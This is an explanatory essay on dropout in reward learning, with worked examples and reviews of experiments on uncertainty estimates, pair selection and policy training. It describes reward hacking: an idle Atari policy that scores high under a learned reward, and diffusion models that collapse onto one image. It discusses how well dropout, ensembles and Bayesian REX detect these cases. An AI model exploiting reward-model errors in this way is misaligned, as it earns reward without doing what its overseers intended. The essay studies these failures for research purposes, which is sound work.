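Reward learning uses dropout in two ways. As a regulariser, dropout runs only during training, where it makes the network rely less on any single unit. The trained reward model then uses all its units and always gives the same state the same reward. Dropout can also stay on after training. The network then gives a different reward for each random set of dropped units, and the spread of these rewards is an estimate of uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed this second use in 2016. It takes less compute to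 train than an ensemble because it needs only one network.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer of a reward network has two units, with weights 1 and 0.5. Adding up each unit's outputs along two trajectories gives a total for the better trajectory that is 2 higher for the first unit and 1 lower for the second. The difference in predicted returns is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the program doubles the kept outputs, and four masks are equally likely:

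| Units kept | Difference in returns | Chance that the better one wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| First only | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Second only | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| Both | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The average difference is 1.5, the same as without dropout, and the variance is 4.25. The average Bradley–Terry loss rises from 0.20 to 0.52, mostly because the model ranks the wrong trajectory higher when the mask keeps only the second unit.

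Dropout affects the scale of the rewards, which a ranking does not determine. Without dropout, doubling both weights lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.05. With dropout, it raises the average loss from 0.52 to 0.71, because the mask that puts the pair in the wrong order then does so by a larger margin. But if both units gave the better trajectory a higher reward, no mask would put the pair in the wrong order, and doubling the weights would lower the loss even with dropout.

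### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

For dropout on the last layer, the variance of the difference d is

Var(d) = p/(1 − p) · (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

where wᵢ is the weight of unit i and xᵢ is the difference between its totals for the two trajectories. In the example, this is 1 × (4 + 0.25) = 4.25. If the noise is small, the average loss is approximately

−log σ(d) + ½ · σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) · Var(d)

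In the example, the formula gives 0.20 + ½ × 0.149 × 4.25 = 0.52. This matches the table, but partly by luck, because the noise here is not small. The corresponding formula is exact when a model is fitted to numerical returns by least squares. Dropout then adds p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²Φᵢ² to the squared error, where Φᵢ is unit i's total along the trajectory.

An L2 penalty penalises all squared weights equally. Dropout multiplies each squared weight by the square of the feature difference, so it penalises a weight more when its unit differs more between the compared trajectories. For rankings, it also penalises pairs for which the model predicts a near tie more than pairs with a clear predicted winner.

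Dropout on the last layer does little to address the coverage gap, because it doesn't penalize the weight of a unit whose total is the same for both trajectories in every training pair. Such a unit might respond only to states that the recordings don't contain, and its weight could keep an arbitrary starting value. An L2 penalty would shrink that weight.

In the door-and-coin example, the labels determine only the sum of the two rewards, and for a given sum the dropout penalty is lowest when the rewards are equal. With a dropout rate of 0.5, least squares assigns about 0.66 to the door, 0.66 to the coin and 0.03 to everything else. This is safer than assigning all the reward to the door, but training a policy on it still doesn't favor the coin over the door.

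Dropout also favours features that many units represent. Spreading a weight evenly over ten identical units cuts the penalty to a tenth of what it would be on one unit. If a network has many units that respond to the human hand and only a few that respond to spilled water, dropout could even push the model to predict reward from the hand.

### When to draw a new mask

A reward network processes one state at a time, so the programmer has to decide how long to keep a mask. Suppose the first unit outputs 1 on 12 steps of the better trajectory and 10 steps of the worse one, while the second unit outputs 1 on 4 and 5 steps. The differences are again 2 and −1, and the average difference in returns is always 1.5, but the variance depends on the masks:

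| Masks | Variance of the difference in returns |
|---|---|
| One mask for both trajectories | 4.25 |
| A new mask at every step | 24.25 |
| One mask per trajectory | 254.25 |

If two trajectories share a dropout mask, whatever they have in common cancels when their predicted returns are compared. With separate masks, even identical trajectories can get different predicted returns. Drawing a new mask at every step has a smaller effect than drawing one per trajectory, because much of the noise averages out along the trajectory.

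Whether the dropout mask stays fixed across a trajectory also matters for measuring uncertainty. A network with a fixed mask acts as one candidate reward function, applying the same rule to every state. If the mask changes at every step, the trajectory's return mixes rewards from many candidates, so the spread of returns doesn't measure how much the candidates disagree. A standard dropout layer draws a new mask for every input, so the programmer has to make all the steps in a trajectory share one.

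### Evidence that dropout improves training

Christiano and colleagues used dropout "in some domains", and Ibarz and colleagues used it too, but both groups combined it with several other regularisers, so their results are weak evidence about dropout itself. Cobbe and colleagues provide more direct evidence, as they found that dropout reduced overfitting in their verifier. However, using a verifier to choose among finished solutions is a milder test than training a policy against it.

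Rose and colleagues tested six dropout rates in rating-based learning, using simulated ratings and three runs per setting. The table shows the true returns of the trained policies for two or six rating classes. "Original" and "midpoint" are the two formulas for the probability of a class.

| Robot, classes, formula | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 2, original | 564 | 614 | 456 | 407 | 599 | 558 |
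| Walker, 2, midpoint | 455 | 458 | 564 | 599 | 555 | 530 |
| Walker, 6, original | 673 | 850 | 627 | 687 | 814 | 733 |
| Walker, 6, midpoint | 620 | 792 | 795 | 711 | 796 | 737 |
| Quadruped, 2, original | 275 | 205 | 173 | 163 | 161 | 350 |
| Quadruped, 2, midpoint | 349 | 482 | 284 | 339 | 405 | 103 |
| Quadruped, 6, original | 454 | 551 | 323 | 323 | 321 | 494 |
| Quadruped, 6, midpoint | 423 | 521 | 559 | 625 | 668 | 525 |
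| Cheetah, 2, original | 584 | 474 | 496 | 550 | 511 | 466 |
| Cheetah, 2, midpoint | 363 | 428 | 461 | 525 | 473 | 489 |
| Cheetah, 6, original | 343 | 471 | 470 | 470 | 425 | 441 |
| Cheetah, 6, midpoint | 398 | 394 | 475 | 431 | 461 | 470 |
| Average | 459 | 520 | 474 | 486 | 516 | 491 |

Rose and colleagues point out that dropout improved the result in eleven of the twelve settings. This is weaker evidence for dropout than it seems, because they compare the best of five dropout rates with a single result without dropout. If dropout had no effect, the best of the five rates would still beat the result without dropout in about ten of the twelve settings.

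The averages are better evidence, and all five dropout rates gave a higher average return than training without dropout. A rate of 5% raised the average by 13% and helped in nine of the twelve settings. But results varied widely between runs. On the quadruped with two classes and the midpoint formula, 5% dropout scored 482 ± 184, compared with 349 ± 180 without dropout. The benefit also depended on the formula. A rate of 25% raised the average from 435 to 560 with the midpoint formula, but lowered it from 482 to 472 with the original one.

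Rose and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 5% for their final setup and warn that a badly chosen rate can greatly reduce performance. The final setup also changed the optimiser, the activation function and the learning rate, so its better results can't be credited to dropout. Other settings may matter more, since the walker with six classes scored above 900 in their test of the judge's confidence but only 673 here without dropout.

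### Sampling reward functions with Bayesian REX

We can better judge whether the spread over masks is a good measure of uncertainty by comparing it with a more principled measure. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) provides one with Bayesian REX, an extension of T-REX that samples many reward functions instead of producing one. Reward functions that make the observed ranking more probable appear more often in the sample.

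The method first trains a network to describe each game state with 64 numbers. The training combines the T-REX loss with auxiliary tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the player's action from two successive states. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. To sample the weights, the algorithm repeatedly proposes a small random change to them. It accepts any change that makes the ranking more probable, and others with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Each step takes little compute because the totals of the 64 numbers along each trajectory never change, so a laptop can produce 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

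On small random grids, Bayesian REX learned well from poor trajectories as long as it had enough of them. With 20 ranked trajectories of random behaviour, the resulting policy fell short of the best one by 0.006 on average. With only two, it fell short by about 1.8. An older Bayesian method that doesn't use rankings fell short by 3.1 with 20 trajectories of the same kind.

For the dropout version, Brown and colleagues trained a T-REX network with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the last layer, sharing one mask across every frame of both trajectories. They drew 50 masks and treated each one as a sampled reward function. They also trained an ensemble of five ordinary T-REX networks. The table shows the scores of policies trained on the learned rewards. The "ranking loss only" column, which leaves out the auxiliary tasks, gives the lower of two reported scores.

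| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, ranking loss only | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,817 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 390 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 473 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 671 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,396 | 1,165 | 388 |

Dropout did best on Beam Rider but much worse than Bayesian REX on the other four games. Each score is an average over 30 episodes, which doesn't show how much the result would change if the policy were trained again. Dropout's lead on Beam Rider and some of its poor results could therefore be partly luck.

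The dropout network's training data is a more likely explanation for its poor results than its lack of auxiliary tasks, because Bayesian REX still did well without those tasks. The dropout network learned from whole trajectories, while Bayesian REX trained its features on as many as 60,000 pairs of segments. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of dropout on the quality of the reward.

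### Can dropout detect a policy that does nothing?

Ideally, a policy that earns high reward by exploiting an error should look risky. Brown and colleagues tested this with an idle policy that never acts. In some games it survives for a very long time without scoring, so even a small positive reward per frame adds up to a high return. For each policy, they calculated a cautious estimate of the return, the value that 95% of the predictions exceed. The table compares the idle policy with the best of four partly trained players. Each method has its own scale, so only the two columns for the same method are comparable.

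| Game | Dropout, player | Dropout, idle | Bayesian REX, player | Bayesian REX, idle | Ensemble, player | Ensemble, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 11 | −3,386 | 32 | −1,557 | −304 | −5,644 |
| Breakout | 29 | 3,912 | 6.2 | 1.0 | −2,140 | −95,987 |
| Enduro | 422 | 850 | 193 | −32 | 270 | −3,876 |
| Seaquest | 214 | 10,479 | 25 | 843 | −837 | −28,210 |
| Space Invaders | 16 | −9 | 64 | 4 | 9 | −312 |

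Dropout ranked the idle policy below the player in two of the five games, Bayesian REX in four, and the ensemble in all five. However, the ensemble also underrated good players, which makes its success less impressive. In Breakout, it predicted an average return of −5,390 for a policy that scored 389 points, perhaps because its networks tended to penalise long games.

Bayesian REX failed on Seaquest, but Brown and colleagues corrected it by adding one idle trajectory at the bottom of the ranking and sampling the weights again. The idle policy's average predicted return fell from 2,472 to −322. Better uncertainty estimates would not have been necessary if the original dataset had included such a trajectory.

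Dropout can miss the idle policy because all the masks belong to the same network and can share an error, just as the members of an ensemble can. If 64 units each add the same small positive reward to an idle frame and the dropout rate is 0.5, the standard deviation over masks is only an eighth of the average return, so the cautious estimate is still about 79% of the average. The measured figure was 65% in Breakout and 78% in Enduro.

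Brown and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection, which they take from a 2016 paper by Ian Osband. A proper estimate of uncertainty should narrow as labels accumulate, but the spread over masks doesn't have to, because it depends on the dropout rate and the weights. In the worked example, the weights give a variance of 4.25 whether they come from ten comparisons or ten million. More labels can change the weights, but they don't directly reduce the dropout noise.

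### Choosing pairs to label

An uncertainty estimate that measures risk poorly can still be useful for choosing the next pair to show a judge, because it only needs to identify pairs whose labels would be informative. Shin and colleagues tested two selection rules and compared dropout, using 30 passes through the network, with an ensemble of seven networks for this purpose.

The disagreement rule calculates the share q of candidate rewards that score the first trajectory higher, then picks the pair with the highest q(1 − q). In the worked example, two of the four masks score the better trajectory higher, so the disagreement is 0.25, the maximum. The information-gain rule measures how much a label would be expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about which candidate is right. It takes the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy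 of the individual predictions. For the four masks, this is 0.63 − 0.39 = 0.24. If every mask predicted an even split, the gain would be zero, because the label would be unpredictable but wouldn't provide evidence for one mask over another.

The table shows results on the five datasets where Shin and colleagues found that the reward matters. A simulated judge labelled the pairs. A policy trained on the true reward scores 100, and a random policy scores 0.

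| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Highway merging | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Dropout did worse than random pairs in nine of the ten comparisons. It had the highest average of any method on three other datasets: HalfCheetah and Hopper recordings that mix medium and expert behaviour, and a second kitchen dataset. But on all three, a trivial reward did nearly as well as the true one, so these wins are weak evidence that dropout led to a better reward.

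Every score is an average of only three runs, and single runs had a large effect. Shin and colleagues also calculated a robust average that gives the middle run four times the weight of each of the others. On the medium maze, this raised the score of dropout with disagreement from 53 to 78 and the score of random pairs from 72 to 91. Dropout still scored lower than random pairs there, but it overtook them on the kitchen task. With the robust average, an ensemble won two of the three comparisons that dropout had won with the plain average.

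The algorithm that trains the policy also matters, and the results above use advantage-weighted regression. Shin and colleagues suggest that dropout works better than ensembles when the policy is trained with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. Their maze results don't clearly support this. On the small maze, dropout with disagreement scored 102 and the better ensemble rule scored 100. On the medium maze, the better dropout rule scored 35 and the better ensemble rule scored 115.

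Dropout scored low even though the pairs it chose produced a more accurate reward model than random pairs did. After ten rounds of labelling on the medium maze, the reward model's held-out accuracy was 80% with dropout and disagreement, compared with 69% with random pairs. On highway merging, the figures were 88% and 84%. In both cases the more accurate reward model led to a worse policy. Shin and colleagues report the same advantage on all six tasks for which they give accuracy figures.

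The comparison also changes more than the choice of pairs, because the dropout method trains a single network with dropout, while the ensemble method trains seven without it. Averaging seven networks may improve the reward even if the selected pairs are no better. The disagreement between dropout passes may also be partly noise of the kind calculated above, if each pass draws a new mask for every state. On a Hopper dataset, going from 15 passes to 60 raised the return by only about 3% with disagreement and 2% with information gain.

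Shin and colleagues also ran a study in which six people compared trajectories from the medium maze. Each participant's data supplied 15 labels for every selection method. For all six people, both dropout rules led to lower returns than random pairs. The average return was 106 for dropout with disagreement, 110 for dropout with information gain, 117 for ensemble disagreement and 120 for random pairs, compared with 135 for the true reward. There were only 100 pairs per person to choose from, which limited how much any selection rule could improve on random selection.

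### Leaving dropout on while the policy trains

Dropout could also stay on while a policy learns from the reward model, which might make errors specific to one mask harder to exploit. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this can't work. They study diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. A diffusion model trained to maximise a learned reward often ends up producing nearly the same image every time, which they call reward hacking.

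The argument starts from the fact that expected reward is a weighted average over images. Without any other constraint, the average is highest when all the probability is on the image with the highest reward. Dropout gives each image a random reward, but only its average over the masks affects the expected reward. That average is itself an ordinary reward function:

r̃(x) = average of r(x, mask) over all masks

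The image with the highest r̃ then gets all the probability, as before. Jena and colleagues use this to explain an earlier report that models still collapsed with dropout rates above 0.95.

The proof is correct about collapse, but it would apply equally to a perfect reward or to an ensemble. Collapse also isn't necessarily a failure outside image generation. If a robot always carries the cup in the best possible way, its owner has no reason to want more variety. The proof doesn't establish whether the behaviour with the highest r̃ is good, which is what matters for reward learning.

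Averaging over masks can change the answer in either direction when dropout acts on earlier layers. Suppose good behaviour has a reward of 10 under every mask, while the reward for bad behaviour depends on two earlier units, a and b, which both output 1. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the four masks change the outputs (a, b) to (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2).

| Reward for the bad behaviour | Without dropout | Average over masks |
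|---|---|---|
| 12 × the smaller of 1 and a + b | 12 | 9 |
| 9 × the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 | 9 | 11.25 |

Averaging lowers the reward for the bad behaviour below 10 in the first row, which corrects the ranking, but raises it above 10 in the second, which creates a new error. Exploitation remains possible in principle, as Jena and colleagues conclude, but averaging can change the size and location of the errors.

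If dropout acts only on the last layer, r̃ is exactly the reward with dropout switched off. Leaving dropout on during policy training then adds noise without changing which policy is best, so there is good reason to switch it off. Dropout may still have improved the weights while the reward model was being trained, and switching it off afterward keeps that benefit.

A policy could also be trained on a cautious reward, such as the average over masks minus a multiple of their spread. This changes which behaviour scores highest, and it requires sampling masks whenever the reward is used. It penalises behaviour whose score varies across masks, but in Breakout nearly all the masks gave a high return for doing nothing.
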